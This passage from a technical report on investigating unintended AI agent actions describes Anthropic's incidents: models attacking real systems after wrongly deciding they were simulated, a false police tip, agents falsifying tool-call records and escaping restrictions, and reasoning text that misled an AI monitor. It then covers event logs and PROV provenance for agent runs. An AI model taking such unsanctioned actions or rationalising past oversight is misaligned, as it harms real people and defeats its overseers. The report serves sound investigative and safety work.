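After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. The search covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and sub-agent logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident that summer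 and scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). All four also came from one partner's environments, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan would detect a different kind of incident.

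The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that regulatory duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that few developers could afford a search on this scale. A company that keeps poor lists of its runs may therefore have less to report.

### A false tip to the police

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four more kinds of incident. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world effects.

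On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms in general.

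Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police described the delay in detecting and reporting the tip as two months and called it "unacceptable". They then found in the website's records that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, which Anthropic's transcript could not have shown.

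A search for unexpected internet access would not have flagged this run, because visiting live web pages was the task. To find it, someone had to think of searching for form submissions. If an inventory had marked which runs had live web access, Anthropic could at least have checked those runs for anything the model had sent. It has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

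### What the models said they believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the three intrusions mainly to a false belief. The models had been told there was no internet, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

The evidence was the models' reasoning text. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if this were the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted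 actors.

By 31 August, Anthropic's preliminary findings were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, it admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements when judging their beliefs. In July, it had only the agent's own account of its reasons, which Wang and colleagues call declared links. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models as well as the misconfiguration. The faults were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

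Anthropic exposed the bias by showing the tool results from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning text during the run, the model had clearly treated about 1% as evidence of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. In the stretch where the internal research model debated whether its surroundings were real, the corresponding figures were 66% in isolation and 31% during the run.

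Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so with the whole run in its context. This does not establish that it was lying, because a long context full of statements about a simulation might lead a model to misread the next result. Anthropic also found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Questioning a stopped run

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at chosen points, added a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. This simulates somebody interrupting the run.

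Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of roughly 1,880, the figure had fallen to about 15%. It dropped to nearly zero after the harness first compacted the context, and was still near zero when the model published the package. After the second compaction, it rose to about 40%. To find out what the model would have said at a given moment, an investigator therefore needs the compacted context, because the full history might produce a different answer.

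When Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When an answer acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why the model was continuing, the model retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plans in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

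By contrast, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of samples that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation to access the system. When asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had none. The original reasoning text hardly mentions permission, so the questioning added this information. However, the answers cannot show that the model had considered permission during the attack, because the question itself may have prompted the thought.

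### Re-running from an edited transcript

Investigators can test a suspected cause without relying on the model's account of itself by changing that cause and checking whether the action changes. In Dana's run, they would take agent A's context from just after it read notes.md, correct the line about vol-7, and have the same model continue from there many times. They would also run many continuations with the line unedited, because the model's output can vary between runs. If *p*₀ is the share of unedited continuations in which A orders the deletion, and *p*₁ is the share after the correction, the estimated effect of the line is *p*₀ − *p*₁. If A ordered the deletion in 60 of 100 unedited continuations and 5 of 100 edited ones, the stale line would account for most of A's tendency to do so at that point.

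Anthropic ran experiments of this type on the three incidents it had found first. The main results were these:

| Model and moment | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Evidence that the system is real | Said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%; went ahead in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | 0% uploaded the package by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
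| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of the task's scope | 90% stopped if it came last in the context, 40% if it came three turns earlier, 0% without it |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the company | A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% acted against the company, compared with 69% unedited |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the company | A banner forbidding access | 23% acted, nearly all by reading only |
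| Opus 4.7, attacking the company | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% acted |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Internal research model, same point | The real company's name replaced by a fictitious one | 0% stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence against the simulation should have made it attack less. That evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. Only an unambiguous statement deterred it, so the stated belief was a cause, but a much weaker one than the reasoning text suggested. The scope reminder results suggest that a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override an instruction.

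Permission was the deciding factor for Opus 4.7. The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs for each edit, so the gap between 69% and 67% may be a single re-run, but the effect of the banner is far too large to be chance. On this evidence, stating which systems were off limits would have been better than making the environment look more obviously real, which an engineer relying on the July account might have tried.

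In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. The re-runs indicate that stopping at that moment was rare, which could not be estimated from the single original transcript. The model might still have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions had carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would have stopped would have passed one half after 13 stretches (1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52). But if the decisions were strongly correlated, it could have gone on indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

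The method has weaknesses. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model invented the tool results, which may not resemble what the real internet would have returned. The earlier part of the transcript stays in the context, so the model may continue a harmful course of action only because it was already under way. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in the same direction in both conditions.

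### Readings from inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of explanation. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word.

Both gave faint hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it had not written down. While it described its surroundings as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning text mentioned a simulation, the autoencoder's explanation indicated a real environment. Of its 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, 103 showed a stable sign of rationalisation.

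Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. The autoencoder can produce false explanations, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, since the model was writing out an argument for continuing. The 4% of answers with a rationalisation signal would be weak evidence alone, but Anthropic uses them as support because they fit with the questioning and the isolated tool results. It still trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although these are the two methods that depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly.

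### Monitors with and without the reasoning text

Reasoning text is sometimes the best evidence in a transcript, but it can also be the most misleading. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the fact and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning text persuaded it that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text and left only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

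For the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning text. Given only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not make it clear that the targets were outside the exercise. The reasoning text would have misled a reviewer in the first case, but a reviewer who ignored it would have missed the second. Running the monitor with and without it and examining the disagreements would have caught both incidents, but would have taken twice as many runs.

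AISI reached a similar view of Mythos 5 from a separate incident. It had deliberately given the model internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

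AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other providers. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

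This is partly a practical recommendation, because in a simulated test the model is right when it says the situation is fake. Anthropic's own replications had this problem. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated capture-the-flag task, and in every one of those runs it wrote that the situation was fake in some way. Its reasoning text is not enough to determine whether it would have behaved better if it had believed the situation was real. The edited re-runs of the real incident come closer to answering that question, and in them the evidence that the system was real made little difference.

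Reasoning text is still useful to an investigator. Anthropic used it to find the remark in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package might be a real attack, and it explains how Opus 4.7 came to choose its target. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents described in their reasoning the tool-call records they were about to falsify. The text is most useful for learning what a model had noticed, what it planned and which explanations are worth testing. It is weaker evidence that a stated reason caused the action, and weaker still of what the model did not consider, because models do not put everything into words.

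Training can also make a model's reasoning text a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the models' reasoning text. It tries to avoid this because it worries that a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning. An investigator who relies on reasoning text would want to know whether the model was trained this way, which only its developer can confirm.

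### What an outside customer can record

Anthropic had the full reasoning text, the models and their internal activations. A company using a model through a provider's API has much less. Bolin writes that with Codex, it gets only a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version. A summary of Mythos 5's run might have kept the conclusion that the internet was simulated and left out the earlier remark that publishing the package would be a real attack. Even with the full text, Anthropic initially gave too much weight to that conclusion.

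The customer can still log everything that passes through its own harness, including the exact context of each call, the text that replaced the history at each compaction, every tool call and result, the model version, and the summary and encrypted reasoning as they arrived. With these records and continued access to the same model version, the customer could question the model from the point where a run stopped, or re-run it with an edited document to test, for example, whether the line in notes.md led agent A to order the deletion. It could not rewrite reasoning that it holds only in encrypted form, or use the interpretability tools, which need access to the model's activations. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines has neither restriction.

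A customer can keep an inventory of its runs without the provider's cooperation. The customer starts each run, so before the model produces any text, the customer's own software can give the run an identifier and record which systems the run can reach.

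## Event sourcing in ActiveGraph and ESAA

A company that logs what passes through its harness usually keeps the log separate from the program's working data. The program changes a value in a database and, if a programmer has set up logging for that change, also writes a line to a file. The file and the database can differ, and an investigator has to work out which is right. Event sourcing avoids this because the program computes its state from the log, so a change that never reached the log has no effect on the state.

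### Computing state from events

Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) described the pattern for business software, but the idea is much older. Bookkeepers add an entry for each payment instead of overwriting the balance, which is the sum of the entries. Databases do something similar internally, for example with the write-ahead log, a list of changes they can use to recover after a crash (Tacnode, *What Is Event Sourcing?*).

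If *s*₀ is the starting state and *e*ₙ is the *n*th event, the rule is

*s*ₙ = apply(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where "apply" is a function that takes a state and one event and returns the next state. Fowler's example is a program that tracks ships. Suppose that the King Roy starts in San Francisco and the Prince Trevor starts at sea:

| State | Event just applied | King Roy | Prince Trevor |
|---|---|---|---|
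| *s*₀ | None | San Francisco | At sea |
| *s*₁ | King Roy departs San Francisco | At sea | At sea |
| *s*₂ | Prince Trevor arrives at Los Angeles | At sea | Los Angeles |
| *s*₃ | King Roy arrives in Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Los Angeles |

A program that kept only current positions would hold only the last row. With the events, anyone can replay the first two and find that the King Roy was at sea at that point. If the Prince Trevor turns out to have docked in Vancouver, they can replace the wrong event and recompute everything after it.

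The recomputed state matches the original only if "apply" gives the same result every time. Fowler imagines a program that looks up an exchange rate while handling an event on 5 December. If someone replays the event on 20 December, a new lookup may return a different rate, so the program has to store the first rate and reuse it. An agent has the same problem every time it calls a model, because the reply can vary.

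### ActiveGraph

ActiveGraph is an open-source system for running agents, created by Yohei Nakajima, who wrote the early agent program BabyAGI in 2023. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) objects that most agent software starts from a conversation loop and adds logging last. In ActiveGraph, the goal, the agent's rules, changes to those rules, tool calls, results and finished work are all events in one log. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp, the person or component that produced it and a pointer to the event that triggered it, if any.

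The software computes a graph from this log. The graph is a network of objects (such as a company, a question or a claim) and the relations between them (such as a claim answering a question). Pieces of code called behaviours run when a change to the graph matches a particular pattern. A behaviour may call a model or a tool, and it adds its results to the log. Those results change the graph and may trigger other behaviours, so no central program has to set the order of the steps.

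To make replay possible, Nakajima requires behaviours to follow a "determinism contract". A behaviour may not read the clock, draw random numbers, generate its own unique identifiers or depend on global variables that change between uses. It may contact anything outside only through ActiveGraph's model and tool functions.

A model call breaks the contract the first time it happens, so ActiveGraph saves the response under a hash of the whole request, including the messages, model name and tool descriptions. During replay, the behaviour sends the same request, and ActiveGraph uses the hash to return the saved response without calling the model. For a tool, the hash covers the tool's name and arguments, which could be a weakness for an investigator. If an agent reads notes.md before and after somebody edits it, the two requests are identical but the results differ, and Nakajima does not explain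 how the cache distinguishes them.

ActiveGraph checks that behaviours obey the contract during a strict replay, not in advance. The replay runs the behaviours again, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference, so a behaviour that read the clock would fail. ActiveGraph also has a permissive mode, which makes a new model call whenever a request no longer matches a saved one, for instance after someone edits a prompt. An investigator would want the strict mode because a permissive replay can mix old responses with new ones.

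A fork copies a run's events up to a chosen point and continues with its own log. If a fork of a 200-step run changes a setting at step 150, the user pays for new model calls only from step 150 onward. ActiveGraph can list the objects, relations and edits that differ between the two runs.

Nakajima demonstrates this with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. It writes questions, searches documents, extracts claims and drafts a memo on each company. The run made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and produced 671 events and a graph of 93 objects and 76 relations. A reader can trace one claim, that a company's third-quarter revenue grew 28% to $42 million, back to the behaviour that created it, the model request it came from, the source document and the supporting evidence.

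The demonstration uses model and tool responses prepared in advance, so two runs give identical logs. This is good evidence that the bookkeeping works, but it doesn't test whether ActiveGraph captures a live run faithfully. The links identify the model call that produced a claim but not which sentence in that call's context the model relied on, a limit that would matter in an investigation.

### ESAA

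ActiveGraph's behaviours can call tools directly. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), short for Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents, describes a design for coding agents that puts a check between the model and the files. The agent cannot write to the project and can only return a structured message that proposes changes to files or reports a problem.

A deterministic program, the orchestrator, checks the message's format and whether the agent's type of task permits the change. For example, a task type may allow edits in only two named folders. If either check fails, the orchestrator logs a rejection. Otherwise, it writes the files, adds events to the log and recomputes the project's task list from the events.

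According to the paper, the log entry comes before any irreversible effect, but the paper's list of steps puts the file writing first. If the orchestrator writes the file first, a crash between the two steps can leave a changed file with no event recording the change.

To verify a run, the software replays every event and writes out the resulting task list in a fixed format, with sorted keys and no spaces, so that equal content produces equal bytes. It then compares the hash of that text with a stored hash. This detects a task list that no longer agrees with the log. The hash covers the tasks, their status and the names of their files, but not the files' contents, so someone could rewrite all the code and the check would still pass. It would also pass if someone altered the log, the task list and the stored hash together. Hash chains address this last problem.

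The paper has two case studies, a landing page for a website and a clinical dashboard with live audio transcription:

| | Landing page | Clinical dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 | 50, of which 31 were complete |
| Events | 49 | 86 |
| Agents | 3 tools in combination | 4, working at the same time |
| Types of event | 15 | 5 |
| Rejected outputs reported | 0 | 0 |

The abstract reports that both the landing page and dashboard projects ended in success, although 19 of the dashboard's tasks were unfinished. Dos Santos Filho simulated the orchestrator for the landing page, so that project does not test the program that is supposed to do the checking.

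The dashboard ran for about 15 hours, and at one point the log recorded six task claims within a minute. The log's 86 events are 30 claims, 30 completions, 17 promotions of a task from the backlog, 8 completed phases and one initial entry. One of the 31 finished tasks therefore has no completion event. The paper does not explain why, but the task may have been complete in the initial list.

The dashboard's log also has no events for file writes or rejections. Dos Santos Filho argues that a reader can infer the orchestrator's internal steps from the sequence of claims and completions. That may be enough to manage a project, but an investigator could not learn from it which lines an agent changed. The count of zero rejections is also uninformative, because the log had no way to record one. The whole log is about 15 kilobytes, or roughly 175 bytes per event, which is too small to include what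 the agents read.

Small demonstrations like these can show that a design is workable, but not how often it fails or whether it still works when an agent misbehaves. Models from three companies kept to ESAA's message format, and its log put the work of four simultaneous agents in a single order. Neither project had a failure for an investigator to explain. Dos Santos Filho concludes only that ESAA's design is technically feasible.

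### Dana's run as an event log

Suppose that the harness in Dana's run had kept an event log with ActiveGraph's fields and the full text of each context:

| No. | Event | Produced by | Triggered by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task received | Dana | – | Free space on staging |
| 2 | Model called | Harness | 1 | A's context |
| 3 | Model replied | A | 2 | Request to read notes.md |
| 4 | File requested | Harness | 3 | notes.md |
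| 5 | File returned | File system | 4 | Full text, with the line that lists vol-7 under staging |
| 6 | Model called | Harness | 5 | A's context, now with the notes |
| 7 | Model replied | A | 6 | Instruction for B to delete vol-7 |
| 8 | Sub-agent started | Harness | 7 | B, with A's instruction |
| 9 | Model called | Harness | 8 | B's context |
| 10 | Model replied | B | 9 | Request to delete vol-7 |
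| 11 | Deletion requested | Harness | 10 | vol-7 and the identity of the access token |
| 12 | Deletion returned | Hosting service | 11 | Success |

The investigator can answer several questions from this log. Event 5 holds the notes as A read them, even if a colleague corrects the file the next morning. Events 7 and 8 show that the order to delete vol-7 came from A, and event 1 shows that Dana never named the volume. Replaying events 1 to 11 produces a state where vol-7 is in place with a deletion pending, and event 12 changes the volume's status to deleted.

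Because the agents worked one step at a time, the "triggered by" pointers lead from event 12 back through every earlier event, relevant or not, so the log does not identify the stale line as the cause.

### Forking the run before A reads the notes

The investigator can test the line as Anthropic tested its real incidents, by forking the run after event 3, when A has asked for notes.md but the harness has not yet fetched it. The fork keeps the first three events. The investigator then removes the stale line from a copy of the file and lets the agents continue. A simulated hosting service must replace the real one, because vol-7 no longer exists and the forks could delete something else.

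A single fork proves little about whether the line caused the deletion. Suppose the investigator runs 20 forks with the original file and 20 with the line removed, and B deletes the simulated vol-7 in 17 of the first set and 1 of the second. B did not delete vol-7 in 3 of the 20 forks that kept the line, so even if the line were irrelevant, a single fork without it would have about a 15% chance of ending without a deletion.

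The 40 forks together are much stronger evidence. The line raised the deletion rate from 5% to 85%. If the line made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in two million. The unedited forks must call the model again after the cut, because if the software reused saved responses for matching requests, all 20 would repeat the recorded deletion.

The result applies to this model, at this point in the run, with the rest of the context unchanged. It doesn't show that the line was the only cause. A harness that asked Dana to confirm deletions might have prevented the harm even with the line still in the file, and the investigator could test that with another set of forks. The one fork that deleted vol-7 without the line is also worth reading, because A must have found another reason to choose that volume.

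### Where full reconstruction fails

Nakajima later qualified the claims made for ActiveGraph. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) separates seven things people may mean when they say a run replays: identical bytes, the same events in order, the same computed state, the same sequence of actions, the same final decision, re-execution without live calls, and an outside world that matches the log.

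Nakajima then examined 5,540 ActiveGraph logs from a public set of experiments and considered every point at which someone could cut one to start a fork, 317,296 in all. The software could recompute the state at every cut. Continuing from there was another matter:

- At 160,076 cuts, the agent had not yet called a model, so a fork could continue freely.
- At 120,969 cuts, a fork could continue if the software reused the recorded responses instead of making the calls again. A fork after event 3 of Dana's run belongs here.
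- At 36,251 cuts, the log had a model request without its response, so a fork could not safely continue.

The experimenters made 121 forks, and all 16,625 events copied into them matched the originals, but every fork began before the first model call. To test a fork that began after a model call, Nakajima had to build a separate example with a prepared stand-in for the model. The evidence that state can be recomputed is therefore strong, but there is little evidence for forks that begin after a model call, which an investigator would usually need.

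**The outside world.** Event 12 records that the hosting service reported success, but not whether the service kept a backup, which only the service can establish. The log of a fork from event 3 contains no deletion of vol-7, but the real volume is still gone. One response is to save the agent's environment as well as its events. L3M, an agent runtime from Amazon, does this for files. It can return an agent to an earlier turn and restore the files that the agent edited through its tools, but it cannot take back a web request or anything else that has left the machine (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026).

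**Effects that bypass the log.** A log can miss the effects of a background script, as the transcripts at OpenAI did. ESAA denies agents direct access to files, and L3M requires every tool to present a token before it touches the file system or the network. Both help, but an investigator still has to trust that the agent had no other way to escape its restrictions, and OpenAI's agents did find a way to escape theirs.

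Parts of the model's input can also be missing from the log. L3M builds the model's context from its log, but it also adds short model-specific notes to each request and does not store them. A harness can record the full input by saving each piece of text once and listing, for each call, the pieces it sent in order. Saving every complete request would take much more storage, because each context repeats the one before. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the saved contexts total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, for only 100,000 tokens of distinct text.

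Developers change the format of events and the code that applies them, so replaying old events may not reproduce the state the program had. Fowler counts it as an advantage that a company can fix a bug, replay the old events and get the state it should have had, but an investigator needs the state the program actually had, including any errors the bug caused. Changing the order of processing can also change the result. In one of Nakajima's examples, two behaviours react to the same event and write different values to the same field, so the final value depends on which runs first.

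The solution is to record the software's version with each run and keep old versions available. This is harder for a customer who does not operate the harness. OpenAI offers to host the Codex harness for developers and to keep improving it (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). The harness is open source, so an investigator could obtain the old code, but would need to know which version OpenAI was using on the day of the run.

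**Intentions and effects.** Event 10 is B's request, event 11 is the harness's request to the hosting service, and event 12 is the service's reply. If the harness crashes between events 11 and 12, the investigator cannot tell from the log whether vol-7 still exists. L3M reduces the uncertainty by recording each action before starting it. A crash can still leave a request without a result, but every action that started has a record, so the investigator knows what to ask the outside service. Nakajima points out that a service may do part of the work before it fails, so even a reported failure does not prove that nothing changed.

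### Durable execution and deployed agents

Many companies already use the same idea, called durable execution, to protect long-running programs from crashes. According to the documentation of Mistral, a French AI company, the program runs again from the top after a crash, but when it reaches a step it had already completed, the system reads the result from the history instead of repeating the step. The program soon returns to the point where it stopped. As in ActiveGraph, this works only if the code between the steps is deterministic.

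Temporal is a widely used system of this type. According to its *Events and Event History*, Temporal can label each event with the user or service that triggered it. It takes the label from the caller's login, so the caller's code cannot forge it. The label would help an investigator with the question of authority, but the operator has to turn the feature on. Temporal can also reset a run, which copies the run's history up to a chosen point and continues from there. Unlike a fork, a reset terminates the original run.

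These histories exist for recovery, which requires them only briefly. Temporal stops a run whose history exceeds 51,200 events, so developers split long runs into several. It also deletes the history of a finished run after a set time. Tracecat's *Temporal retention* describes configurations that set this time to 24 hours in some installations and 30 days in another. A company could keep the histories longer, but they may contain personal data that it has a duty to erase.

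Some deployed agents run on such systems. Temporal lists Replit Agent, a programming agent, as a customer, and ZenML's *Building reliable production AI agents with durable execution infrastructure* gives the web version of Codex as another example.

The developers of OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, rebuilt it around an event log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from 433 recorded conversations with 39,870 events. The median conversation took up 380 kilobytes, and the software could recompute its state in about 4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call that takes seconds. When OpenHands shortens an agent's context, it logs the summary and which events the summary replaced, and it keeps the originals. An investigator can therefore check whether an instruction such as "leave production alone" was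 no longer in the agent's context. But OpenHands keeps some settings, including the rule for when the agent must ask for approval, in a separate file that it overwrites at each change.

Anthropic's hosted agents also write to an append-only log, which Anthropic stores outside the harness. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. The harness may transform events before passing them to the model, so the log may not match exactly what the model saw. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes how Codex also saves its sessions so that users can resume or fork them. Users can run quick tasks without saving a session file, using an option Vaughan (2026) describes in *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*.

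Anthropic and OpenAI present these logs as a way to resume work, and neither promises that someone could later reproduce each context exactly. An investigator who needs only a history might do as well with an ordinary audit log. arc42's *Event sourcing* recommends one when nobody has to compute state from it, because it takes less effort. The advantage of event sourcing is that the product depends on its own record. If the harness failed to log tool results, agents would resume with gaps in their history, and the developers would probably notice. They might not notice a missing approval, because the agent can resume without it.

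## W3C PROV: recording what was derived from what

An event log records the order of the steps in a run, but not which earlier texts a later one was made from. PROV is a vocabulary for recording this. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group collected use cases in 2009 and 2010, and a working group published the resulting twelve documents on 30 April 2013. Four of them are formal W3C Recommendations, including the data model and the rules for checking a record.

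### Entities, activities and PROV agents

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three types of thing. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a storage volume. An activity, such as a model call, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. A PROV agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another PROV agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so Dana, her employer, A and B are all PROV agents.

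Because an entity has fixed aspects, a file that changes is recorded as more than one entity. If a colleague corrects notes.md the morning after the deletion, the corrected file gets its own identifier, and the record still points to the version that A read.

Six relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Meaning | Example from Dana's run |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | A's second model call used the text of notes.md |
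| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | The same call produced A's order to B |
| wasDerivedFrom | Something turned one entity into another, or built the new one from the old | A's order came partly from the notes |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced, without naming it | B's model call used something from A's |
| wasAssociatedWith | A PROV agent had a role in an activity | B had a role in the deletion |
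| actedOnBehalfOf | One PROV agent acted for another, who keeps some of the responsibility | B acted for A |

The relations point from a result back to its source, so an investigator can start at the harm and follow them.

### Dana's run in PROV

In slightly simplified notation, the main statements are:

```
used(call-1, task)
wasGeneratedBy(read-request, call-1)
used(read-file, read-request)
used(read-file, notes-v1)
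wasGeneratedBy(notes-text, read-file)
used(call-2, task)
used(call-2, notes-text)
wasGeneratedBy(order, call-2)
used(call-3, order)
wasGeneratedBy(delete-request, call-3)
used(deletion, delete-request)
wasInvalidatedBy(vol-7, deletion)

wasAssociatedWith(call-2, A)
wasAssociatedWith(call-3, B)
wasAssociatedWith(deletion, B)
actedOnBehalfOf(B, A, deletion)
actedOnBehalfOf(A, Dana, call-2)
```

Here call-1 and call-2 are A's model calls, call-3 is B's, and notes-v1 is the version of the file from that day. The wasInvalidatedBy relation marks the end of an entity's existence.

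To find the source of the error, the investigator starts at vol-7 and traces back through eight links. The deletion destroyed vol-7 and used B's request, which came from call-3. Call-3 used A's order, which came from call-2, and call-2 used the text that read-file took from notes-v1, the file with the stale line. The chain of responsibility is shorter. B had a role in the deletion and acted for A, and A acted for Dana.

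The second chain does not record what Dana had permitted. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record does not show how much responsibility each one bears. Similarly, actedOnBehalfOf connects A to Dana whether A kept to her request or went far beyond it. A PROV record can attach her instruction to an activity as a "plan", but someone still has to compare the plan with what happened.

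Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend for this reason keeping separate graphs of who passed authority to whom and where content came from. In Dana's run, the authority covered staging, but the name vol-7 came from an unverified file. An investigator can see the fault only by combining the two graphs. PROV can hold both, but it has no relation for permission itself, so dedicated authorization records supply that information.

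### What a checker can detect

*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) defines when a PROV record is valid. A checking program first adds any statements that the existing ones imply. For example, if call-3 used something that call-2 produced, the program adds a statement that call-2 informed call-3. It then merges statements about the same item and looks for contradictions, such as one activity with two different start times, an item that is both an entity and an activity, or events in an impossible order.

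The ordering check could catch a confusion between versions of a file. Suppose a colleague writes an incident report based on A's order, then uses the report to correct notes.md. The logging software mixes up the two versions of notes.md and records that A's order was derived from the corrected one. But the corrected notes derive from the report, which derives from the order. PROV requires a derived entity to be strictly newer than its source, so the order would have to be newer than itself, and the check fails.

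The same mistake would pass the check if the software had written only "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" statements. PROV allows an activity to produce one thing before it uses another, so these statements alone do not form an impossible cycle. The check also ignores clock times, although a program may warn about times that look wrong.

A valid record is therefore consistent, but it may be incomplete or false. PROV generally treats a missing item as unknown rather than absent. A record that omits who had a role in the deletion is still valid, and so is an invented record without contradictions. Cheney and colleagues recommend checking validity but do not require it.

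### When the whole context looks like a cause

*GRADE* (2026), which compares ways of drawing an agent's run as a graph, notes that PROV does not link steps that ran in sequence but exchanged nothing. This should help an investigator ignore irrelevant steps, but the advantage mostly disappears for a single agent because each model call receives the history of the earlier ones.

Suppose that an agent has 40 documents in its context and makes 10 successive model calls, and that the output of each call joins the context. The first call uses 40 entities, the second uses 41 and the tenth uses 49. If the tenth output is a request to delete something, it has 49 ancestors among the entities, namely the 40 documents and the 9 earlier outputs. The 10 calls bring the total to 59. With *D* documents and *n* calls,

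entity ancestors = *D* + (*n* − 1)

"used" links = *nD* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

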